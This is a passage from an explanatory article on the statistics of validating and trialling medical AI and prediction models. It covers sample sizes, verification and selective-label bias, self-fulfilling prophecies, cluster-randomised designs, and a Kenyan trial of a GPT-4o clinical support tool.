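The requirement also depends on the chosen interval width, rising from 949 patients to 2,137 when the interval for the slope narrows from 0.3 to 0.2. A width of 0.3 for the slope is not equivalent to a width of 0.1 for the c statistic, so part of the gap between the rows reflects the investigators' choices. Rarer outcomes require more patients. For a model predicting whether blood clots will return within three years, as they do in about one patient in ten, Whittle and colleagues cite a requirement of 14,250 patients for a slope interval 0.2 wide.

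### Net benefit

Doctors use a predicted risk to decide whether to act, for instance by starting treatment. The risk at which they would act is the threshold, z. A doctor who would treat at a 20% risk is accepting four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct alert. In general the weight is z / (1 − z), and for N patients

net benefit = (correct alerts / N) − (false alarms / N) × z / (1 − z)

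Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and a model flags 80 of them along with 180 of the other 900. At a 20% threshold, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.035. Treating everyone gives 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125, and treating nobody gives 0. Using the model is therefore the best of the three policies, equivalent to correctly treating 35 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. However, this does not show clinical benefit, because the calculation is based on the assumption that treatment helps the patients who need it.

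In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) question whether a narrow interval is the right goal for net benefit, since what matters is whether the study picks the best policy. In the example, if a study had 20 events and the model found 16 of them, the interval for its sensitivity would run from 58% to 92%. Even at 58%, with false alarms unchanged, the net benefit would be 0.013, which is better than treating nobody. Sadatsafavi and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a study of a given size will identify the policy with the highest true net benefit, and how much patients stand to gain from the extra information. For the Covid-19 model, the calculation based on that gain required far fewer patients than the one based on calibration.

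A sample that meets a precision target can still be too small to compare a model with treating everyone. The 38 patients in the table are enough for an interval of the chosen width at a 10% threshold. But the sensitivity and specificity that Whittle and colleagues report imply a net benefit of 0.371 for the model and 0.367 for treating everyone. Among 38 patients, the model would spare about three people unnecessary treatment, which is far too few to show which policy is better.

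### Using the same test set again

All these intervals assume that researchers test one model once. If they test many versions on the same patients and report the best score, some of that score is luck. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) gives the example of 1,000 programs that each guess the results of 20 coin flips. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 1,000 will.

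In a simulated skin cancer competition with 3,000 cases, only 51 of them melanomas, all 1,000 entries had a true AUC of 0.90, yet the best score averaged 0.956. The simulation treated the entries as independent, which overstates this gap because real competitors often build similar models that make similar mistakes.

Evidence from outside medicine suggests that choosing a model's settings on the test data often inflates its measured accuracy only slightly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) trained 36,000 models and compared this practice with choosing settings on separate data. Using the test data raised measured accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points on a set of 60,000 images, but by up to 2.8 points on the smallest language task, which had 2,767 examples. The ranking of the models barely changed, which is reassuring for someone who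 only wants to know which model is best. But a hospital needs to know how many patients the model will miss, and the inflation directly affects that estimate. Medical test sets with a few dozen events are also closer to the small end of this range.

A test set can reliably score fewer submissions when each one receives more detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that if a benchmark scores entries on a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With more criteria, the required size can grow with the square root of that number. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

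### Moving to another hospital

A large test set from one hospital gives a precise estimate of a model's accuracy at that hospital only. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care and found that 84 (14.7%) had tested their model at a new hospital. The AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in about one in 20. Even these tests had limited variety, since 36 of the 84 studies used only two well-known American databases.

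Some of the drop in AUC at new hospitals comes from overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of the original patients that do not recur elsewhere. Hospitals also differ in their patients, treatments and record-keeping. AUC will be lower at a hospital whose patients are all similarly ill, even if every predicted risk is right, because similar patients are harder to rank.

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien et al., 2024) describes a commercial sepsis model whose performance varied widely between hospitals. The model appears to have used doctors' antibiotic orders to calculate its score, so some of its alerts came when doctors already suspected infection. Performance can also change within one hospital. When Covid-19 arrived, alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital switched the model off.

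Most published models never face a test in a new setting. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, found that 3.7% of machine-learning articles in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 mentioned external validation. They searched only titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some. Reviewers who examined individual studies mostly found higher shares:

- 5.5% of the records in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a broad review that also counted tests at several centres
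- 21 of 169 kidney disease studies (12%) in Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, only 12 of which assessed calibration
- 21.6% of the models in *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025), none of them a machine-learning model
- one-third of the studies in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025), where the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1

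Hellmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at the company x-cardiac, propose that each hospital test a model on its own past patients before using it, adjust it where necessary, and repeat the process regularly. They acknowledge that a hospital may have too little data when outcomes are rare. A hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month would need seven months to collect the 140 required for a confidence interval 10 points wide, and the model's performance could change in that time.

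## How do the outcomes in medical records mislead?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. It can mislead if recorded outcomes are wrong or if patients with a recorded outcome differ from those without one. Hospitals keep records to treat patients, so an outcome usually appears only if someone tested the patient, treated them or stayed in touch. These gaps can distort both a model's measured accuracy and what the model learns.

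### Testing only the patients the AI flags

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and its true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%. Doctors give a confirmatory test to every patient the AI flags but to only 10% of the rest.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (all tested)** | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| **Not flagged, but tested** | 2 | 72 | 74 |

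In a study that uses only the tested patients, the AI flagged 80 of the 82 ill patients and cleared 72 of the 252 healthy ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% and its specificity 29%. Verification bias distorts both figures. The share of flagged patients who are ill (80 of 260, or 31%) is still correct, because doctors tested every flagged patient.

Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, describe the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes devised. It assumes that the tested patients in each group represent the whole group:

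corrected sensitivity = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of tested patients in each group who were ill. In the example, 2 of the 74 tested unflagged patients were ill, which implies 20 among all 740. The corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The same method gives 720 healthy unflagged patients, so the corrected specificity is 720 / (720 + 180), also 80%.

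The correction works only if, among patients with the same AI result, doctors' choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is ill. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Doctors may well violate it by testing the unflagged patients who look unwell. If their 74 tests had found 10 ill patients instead of 2, the formula would estimate 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%.

Arifin and Yusof applied several corrections to data from a heart scan (not an AI) that detects narrowed coronary arteries. Only 471 of the 2,688 patients scanned had the invasive test that confirms the diagnosis.

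| Analysis | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients only | 97.5% (95.3% to 99.7%) | 14.4% (10.2% to 18.6%) |
| Corrected, assuming testing depended only on the scan result | 81.9% (68.1% to 93.1%) | 59.2% (55.4% to 62.4%) |
| Corrected, allowing testing to depend on the disease itself | 71.2% (62.2% to 80.1%) | 64.4% (55.7% to 73.1%) |

The uncorrected sensitivity has the narrowest interval of the three, but it is probably the furthest from the truth. Choosing between the two corrected rows requires judging why doctors tested some patients and not others.

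Corrected estimates are also unstable when the study finds few missed cases. In the example of 1,000 patients, finding one ill patient among the 74 instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 80% to 89%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the confirmatory test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, making them about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 fully tested people. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

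Researchers can avoid relying on doctors' choices by testing every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, tried this on an algorithm that uses diagnosis and treatment codes to detect breast cancer recurrence. They had already read every patient's chart, so they knew its true sensitivity for recurrence within three years was 63%. They then repeatedly drew random samples of 125 unflagged patients and estimated the sensitivity from each. The estimates averaged 66% but ranged from about 45% to 87%, because recurrences were so rare among unflagged patients that each sample contained only a few.

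In cancer screening, a registry can help identify missed cancers by recording those that appear after a negative result. Sossavi, Roy and Molière's *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million mammograms and found that AI-supported reading detected about as many cancers as conventional reading (risk ratio 1.01, interval 0.96 to 1.07). But only seven of the studies checked negative screens against a cancer registry. The other six counted only cancers found at screening, so they could not show how many cancers both methods had missed. Many of the studies also ran the AI on old mammograms. If the AI flagged a cancer that the original radiologists had overlooked, nobody would have done a biopsy at the time, and without later follow-up the finding would count as a false alarm.

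### Outcomes that exist only for some patients

Verification bias is one case of a wider problem called selective labels, in which outcomes exist only for the patients whom doctors chose to test or treat. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* describes this bias in thyroid nodules, where pathologists usually confirm the diagnosis only after a surgeon removes the nodule. Nodules that doctors monitor instead are probably more often benign, and most studies leave them out. An AI trained and tested on removed nodules is therefore likely to look more accurate than it would be among all the patients whose nodules doctors need to assess.

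Sometimes no further testing could supply the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another event, such as organ failure, had intervened. If developers label all these patients as "did not recover", the model largely learns when doctors stop treatment. If developers instead leave them out, they train and test the model on the other 43%, who may be quite different from those excluded.

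Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared these estimates with the predictions of several models. Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for the others. Training their own model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts' estimates are guesses, so the comparison cannot show which model was right. But a hospital that chose a model by its AUC on the known outcomes would not know how well it predicted for the others, who made up more than half of the patients.

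Statisticians can try to correct for selective labels by giving extra weight to patients who have outcomes and who resemble those without. This requires records of everything that influenced the decision to treat, but doctors often don't record their bedside impressions. Another approach uses differences between doctors. If one doctor continues treatment where another would stop, the first doctor's patients supply outcomes that the second's lack. This works only if the two doctors see similar patients.

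Once an AI is in use, it may also change which tests clinicians order. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) covers BEACON AI, which predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. Clinicians ordered tests in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. Some of the difference may be because patients were sicker when the alarm went off. The model's risk score also depended partly on how recently clinicians had ordered laboratory tests, so it could fall because the data were old rather than because the patient was improving.

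### When treatment changes the outcome

A useful model can look inaccurate when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted, because those warnings then count as false alarms. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients will go into septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and 60 of them would do so without extra treatment. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent 40 of those 60 cases, the records will show 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms. Better treatment would make the model look even worse. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring how often clinicians act on a model's output. If they usually do, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

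Predictions can also cause the outcomes they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital decides not to offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 0%.

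van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

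Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive after six months. Without radiotherapy, survival in the slow group is the same, but only 20 of the fast group survive. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months. It also widens the survival gap between the groups, which makes it easier to predict who will survive, so the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

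The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose a model separates 100 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack from 100 with a 10% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. If doctors then give the drug to the high-risk group and it halves their risk, there are 20 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer.

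| Policy based on the model | Effect on patients | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop radiotherapy for patients with low predicted survival | 20 more deaths | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Start a preventive drug for patients at high predicted risk | 20 fewer heart attacks | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the helpful one. For calibration, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was well calibrated on past patients will stay so after deployment only if it makes no difference to outcomes, either because patients get the same treatment as before or because the change in treatment has no effect on them. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive once the hospital acts on the prediction.

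The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, and a change in AUC or calibration there may only reflect a change in the mix of patients. In simulations of the simple case with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose, sometimes by more than 0.1.

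A silent trial runs the model without showing its output to clinicians, which keeps the model's influence out of the data. But the patients still receive their usual treatment, and the trial cannot show what clinicians would do with the predictions. Developers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, but these need data from randomised trials, or records that contain every important reason why doctors chose one treatment over another. To find out whether a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

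### When the records measure the wrong thing

A record can be accurate and complete but measure something other than health. In a well-known 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used American algorithm that selected patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs, because sicker people usually cost more to treat. But costs also depend on access to care. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores.

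*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting this problem would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the algorithm against its own target would not have revealed it. If two patients are equally ill but one patient's care costs $12,000 a year and the other's $6,000, a model that predicts both costs exactly gets a perfect score, yet rates the second patient as half as needy.

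Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The case is now a standard warning. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has evaluators check whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that, as of 2024, there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use for bias.

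*Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how several American medical societies have removed race from their clinical formulas. That addresses a different problem, because costs would have been a misleading target whether or not the algorithm used race. The remedy was therefore to change what it predicted.

Replacing costs with recorded diagnoses would only partly help, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. The checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all predicted stroke. These are irrelevant to stroke but are signs that a person uses a lot of healthcare.

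### Patients who drop out of the records

If some kinds of patients are more likely than others to leave a hospital's records, the ones who remain give a distorted picture.

In Tang and colleagues' breast cancer data, only 1,649 of 3,336 patients could be included in the five-year analysis. It counted patients whose cancer returned at any time within five years, but counted patients without a recurrence only if their records covered the full five years. Some of the excluded patients had probably been diagnosed too recently to have five years of records. The analysis found 156 recurrences, a rate of 9.5%. If none of the excluded patients had a recurrence, the rate among all 3,336 would be 4.7%.

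Survival analysis makes better use of incomplete records by counting each patient for as long as they are observed. Suppose cancer returns in 10 of 100 patients in the first year. Of the remaining 90, 45 then leave the hospital's records, and cancer returns in 5 of the 45 who stay. Three ways of calculating the two-year recurrence rate give different answers:

- Dropping the 45 who left gives 15 recurrences in 55 patients, or 27%.
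- Assuming that none of them had a recurrence gives 15 in 100, or 15%.
- Survival analysis multiplies the chances of getting through each year without a recurrence, 90/100 × 40/45 = 80%, which gives a recurrence rate of 20%.

The last answer is right if the patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If their risk was twice as high, perhaps because sicker patients moved to a specialist centre, 10 of the 45 would have had a recurrence and the true rate would be 25%.

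Medical records can also make a good tool look harmful if they miss more outcomes at some clinics than at others. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a complication whether or not their clinic uses an AI tool, but the tool reminds staff to call patients after treatment, so they learn of more complications. If clinics with the tool record 90 of the 100 complications and other clinics record 60, the tool appears to increase complications by half.

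*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* shows how much a few missing results can change a measured sensitivity. Among 1,051 patients with diabetes, the AI caught all 25 who had eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist, a sensitivity of 100%. But 33 patients lacked a complete reference examination. The AI had flagged 18 of them (55%), compared with 26% of the patients in the analysis, and cleared the other 15. If three of those 15 had the disease, the sensitivity would be 89%, and if all 15 did, it would be 62.5%. The worst case is unlikely, but calculating it requires no assumptions about why the results are missing.

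### Why more of the same data does not help

Errors due to chance tend to cancel out as a study grows, but errors due to the way hospitals collect outcomes do not. In the verification example, increasing the number of patients from 1,000 to 10,000 would produce 10 times as many flagged and tested cases in the same proportions. The table shows the estimated sensitivity for increasing numbers of patients, when the true value is 80%. The corrected intervals account for chance variation in the number of missed cases that the extra tests find.

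| Patients screened | Tested patients only (95% interval) | Begg and Greenes correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% (92% to 99%) | 80% (54% to 94%) |
| 10,000 | 98% (96% to 98%) | 80% (72% to 86%) |
| 100,000 | 98% (97% to 98%) | 80% (78% to 82%) |

With 1,000 patients, the uncorrected interval already excludes the true value, and adding patients only narrows it around the wrong one. The corrected estimate approaches the true value as patients are added, but only because the example assumes that doctors chose the unflagged patients for testing at random. If they had favoured patients who looked ill, so that 10 rather than 2 of every 74 they tested were ill, the corrected estimate would approach 44% instead.

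## How many patients does it take to show a better outcome?

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with medical records, because researchers randomly choose which patients get the tool and follow everyone in the same way. But it needs enough patients to distinguish a real improvement from chance variation. For rare outcomes, that can take tens of thousands of people.

### From the size of the effect to the size of the trial

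Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients get worse after their visit, and researchers want to know whether an AI tool lowers that rate. They use the tool for a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare the two groups. Even if the tool does nothing, the groups' rates will differ somewhat by chance. The standard error of the difference measures the typical size of this chance variation, and it halves when the trial has four times as many patients.

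By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that size, about half of all trials would fall short by bad luck. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.842 standard errors larger. *Statistical primer* gives the resulting formula for the number of patients in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

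Here p₁ is the rate without the tool, p₂ is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. If the tool cuts the rate from 2% to 1%, the two terms in the brackets are 0.337 and 0.145. The square of their sum is 0.232, and dividing by 0.01² gives about 2,300 patients per group. If the tool cuts the rate only to 1.6%, the numerator rises to 0.277, but the denominator falls to 0.004², so the trial needs about 17,300 patients per group.

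| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per group | Events expected in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 60 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 | 71 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 | 624 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 73,200 | 2,780 |

The number of patients needed follows from the number of events needed, shown in the last column. Detecting a halving of the outcome rate takes 60 to 70 events whether the outcome is common or rare, but it takes more patients to produce that many events when the outcome is rare. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more events. Raising the power from 80% to 90% increases every figure by about a third.

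### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

The formula assumes that each patient's outcome is independent of the others'. That is reasonable if a computer randomises patients one by one, as in the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts. But a clinician who learns something from the tool in one consultation may apply it in the next, when the tool is off, so the comparison group benefits too. Many trials avoid this by randomising clinicians instead of patients, so all of a clinician's patients are in the same group.

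Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, since some clinicians are better than others and some see sicker people. The hundredth patient of one clinician therefore adds less information than the first patient of another. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the number of patients by the design effect:

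design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of patients per clinician. ICC, the intracluster correlation coefficient, is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than patients of different clinicians, and 1 if each clinician's patients all have the same outcome. With 90 patients per clinician, an ICC of 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number of patients a trial needs from 4,600 to about 7,000.

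Adding patients per clinician helps less and less. With the same ICC and 100 clinicians seeing 90 patients each, the 9,000 patients are equivalent to about 6,000 independent patients. If each clinician sees 900, the 90,000 patients are equivalent to about 14,900, and no number of patients would take the total above 17,900. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% takes 34,700 independent patients in all, so 100 clinicians could never be enough. The trial would need at least 195, and far more if each saw a realistic number of patients. When clinicians see different numbers of patients, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average in the calculation if the numbers are similar, and describes using the largest as the cautious choice.

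Randomising clinicians does not always keep the two arms of a trial separate. If an AI tool leads some doctors to order more scans, their colleagues' patients may wait longer for the same scanner. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that when clinicians compete for limited resources, investigators may have to randomise whole sites, which leaves far fewer units to compare. With 16 clinics and an ICC of 0.0056, a trial could never provide more information than about 2,900 independent patients would, too few to detect even a halving from 2% to 1%. The ICC may be lower for a whole clinic than for one clinician, which would raise that limit.

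### When the tool changes care for only some patients

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) points out that an AI risk-prediction model affects patients only through the decisions people make with it. Patients whose care stays the same gain nothing from it, and including them in a trial shrinks the average effect.

*The distillation method* calls this dilution. Suppose a tool cuts the risk of getting worse from 2% to 1%, but only for the 40% of patients whose care it changes. The average risk in the AI group is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.6%. A trial now needs 17,300 patients per group to detect the benefit, instead of the 2,300 it would need if the tool changed every patient's care.

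In general, if the tool changes care for a fraction d of patients, the average effect shrinks to d times its full size. The required number of patients depends on the square of the effect, so it grows by about 1/d². If d is a half, the trial needs four times as many patients; if d is a tenth, it needs 100 times as many. (For d = 0.4 the rule gives a factor of 6.25, while the full formula gives 7.5, because outcomes vary more at 1.6% than at 1%.)

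The rule assumes that the patients whose care changes have the same risk as everyone else. In the British stethoscope trial, the number of examinations with the device was under 2% of the number of registered patients, so the rule would multiply the required sample size by about 3,000. The actual increase was much smaller because GPs examined people with symptoms, who account for far more than 2% of new heart failure diagnoses. If a tool changes care for 10% of patients but half of all events occur among them, the required sample size grows about fourfold rather than a hundredfold.

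Investigators cannot easily correct for dilution in the analysis, because comparing only the patients whose clinicians followed the AI would bring back confounding. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* therefore recommends planning a larger trial, based on a realistic estimate of how many people will not follow the treatment. Other designs reduce dilution by enrolling only patients for whom the tool could make a difference.

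### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran into all of these problems. It took place in 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and treats patients independently.

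The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to read what the officer types into the patient's electronic record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers get the advice without asking and can ignore it. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient.

The team randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and kept them in the same group throughout. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit knew which group the patients were in. Two members of a panel of six family physicians reviewed each reported problem, also without knowing the group.

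The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient died, came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a life-threatening event. This endpoint mixes patient outcomes with process measures, since an inappropriate prescription counts even if the patient recovers.

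The team assumed that 2% of patients would fail without the tool and chose a sample size to detect a drop to 1% with 80% power. They allowed for a design effect of 1.5 and the loss of 10% of patients, and set a target of 9,000. The formula above gives about 7,700 on the same assumptions, so the target left some margin.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
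| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, and for rare events an odds ratio is close to a risk ratio. The adjusted result therefore suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, but it is not statistically significant. The interval is about as wide as a design effect of 1.4 would make it, so the planning assumption about clustering was about right.

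The team lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. At a failure rate of 2%, those patients would have added one or two failures, so the imbalance matters only if they did much worse than everyone else.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The AI group had slightly more failures than the comparison group, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI. The team randomised officers, not patients, and officers work at different clinics, so the two groups drew patients from the clinics in very different proportions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 8.6% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% and 13%.

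If some clinics have sicker patients, this can reverse the result. Here is an invented example with two clinics, in which the tool helps at both:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 fail (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 fail (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 fail (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 fail (1.75%) |

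The tool appears harmful overall only because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem, and the adjusted analysis in Kenya did roughly this.

The adjustment for officers may also have contributed. Suppose a few officers in the AI group had many failures, perhaps because they saw the most difficult cases. The raw count would include them all, but the adjusted analysis would partly attribute them to the officers and give them less weight.

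Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and their tables do not give failures by clinic, so neither explanation is certain. They report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker support than it seems because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, making the clinics look more alike than their own data would.

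The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, since the raw one mixes the effect of the tool with differences between clinics. But 196 failures among 103 officers is only about two each, which makes it hard to separate an officer's skill from luck. The estimate also changed direction after adjustment, so it deserves less confidence than one that barely moved.

Accurate news reports can leave readers with opposite impressions of whether treatment failures rose or fell. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave treatment failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it.

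### Too few events, or too small an effect?

Agweyu and colleagues write that an event rate "lower than anticipated" limited the trial's precision. But they had planned for 2% of the comparison group to fail, and 2.0% did. The patients they analysed had 196 failures in total, more than the roughly 140 expected if the tool had halved the rate as they hoped.

The team acknowledges that they observed a smaller effect than they had planned for. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, half of the ten per 1,000 they had designed the trial to detect. If the true effect is five per 1,000, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it statistically significant.

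Halving treatment failure was an ambitious goal for a tool of this kind. Many patients in primary care have illnesses that clear up without treatment, so better decisions have little effect on their outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, told the University of Birmingham that meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes. Penda Health also audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, so there is less to improve than at an ordinary clinic.

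Clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice, which diluted the effect further. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. If only full adherence changed a patient's care, the 1/d² rule would multiply the required number of patients by 26. If partial adherence helped just as much, the factor would be 1.7. Consultations without a red alert dilute the effect again, except where a yellow alert changed something. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases, which suggests that following the advice more closely might have helped.

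An earlier version of the tool had a similar problem. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a study at the same clinics, clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk in their original notes in 118 encounters, but in another 115 it recommended something actively harmful, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. A trial measures only the net effect, so harms like these can cancel out part of a real benefit.

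The difference between the two groups may also have narrowed because officers in both worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other. For a time, a configuration error gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, but this affected only 45 encounters, too few to explain the result.

### Better notes, similar prescriptions

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult did better on all three measures:

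- The odds of a higher rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (interval 1.28 to 2.36).
- For the treatment plan, they were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34).
- For the completeness of the notes, they were 1.68 times as high (1.24 to 2.27).

These differences are clear in a sample of only about a fifth of the trial because every note gets a rating, whereas only one patient in 50 has a treatment failure. Process measures are attractive mainly because they can show a difference with fewer patients.

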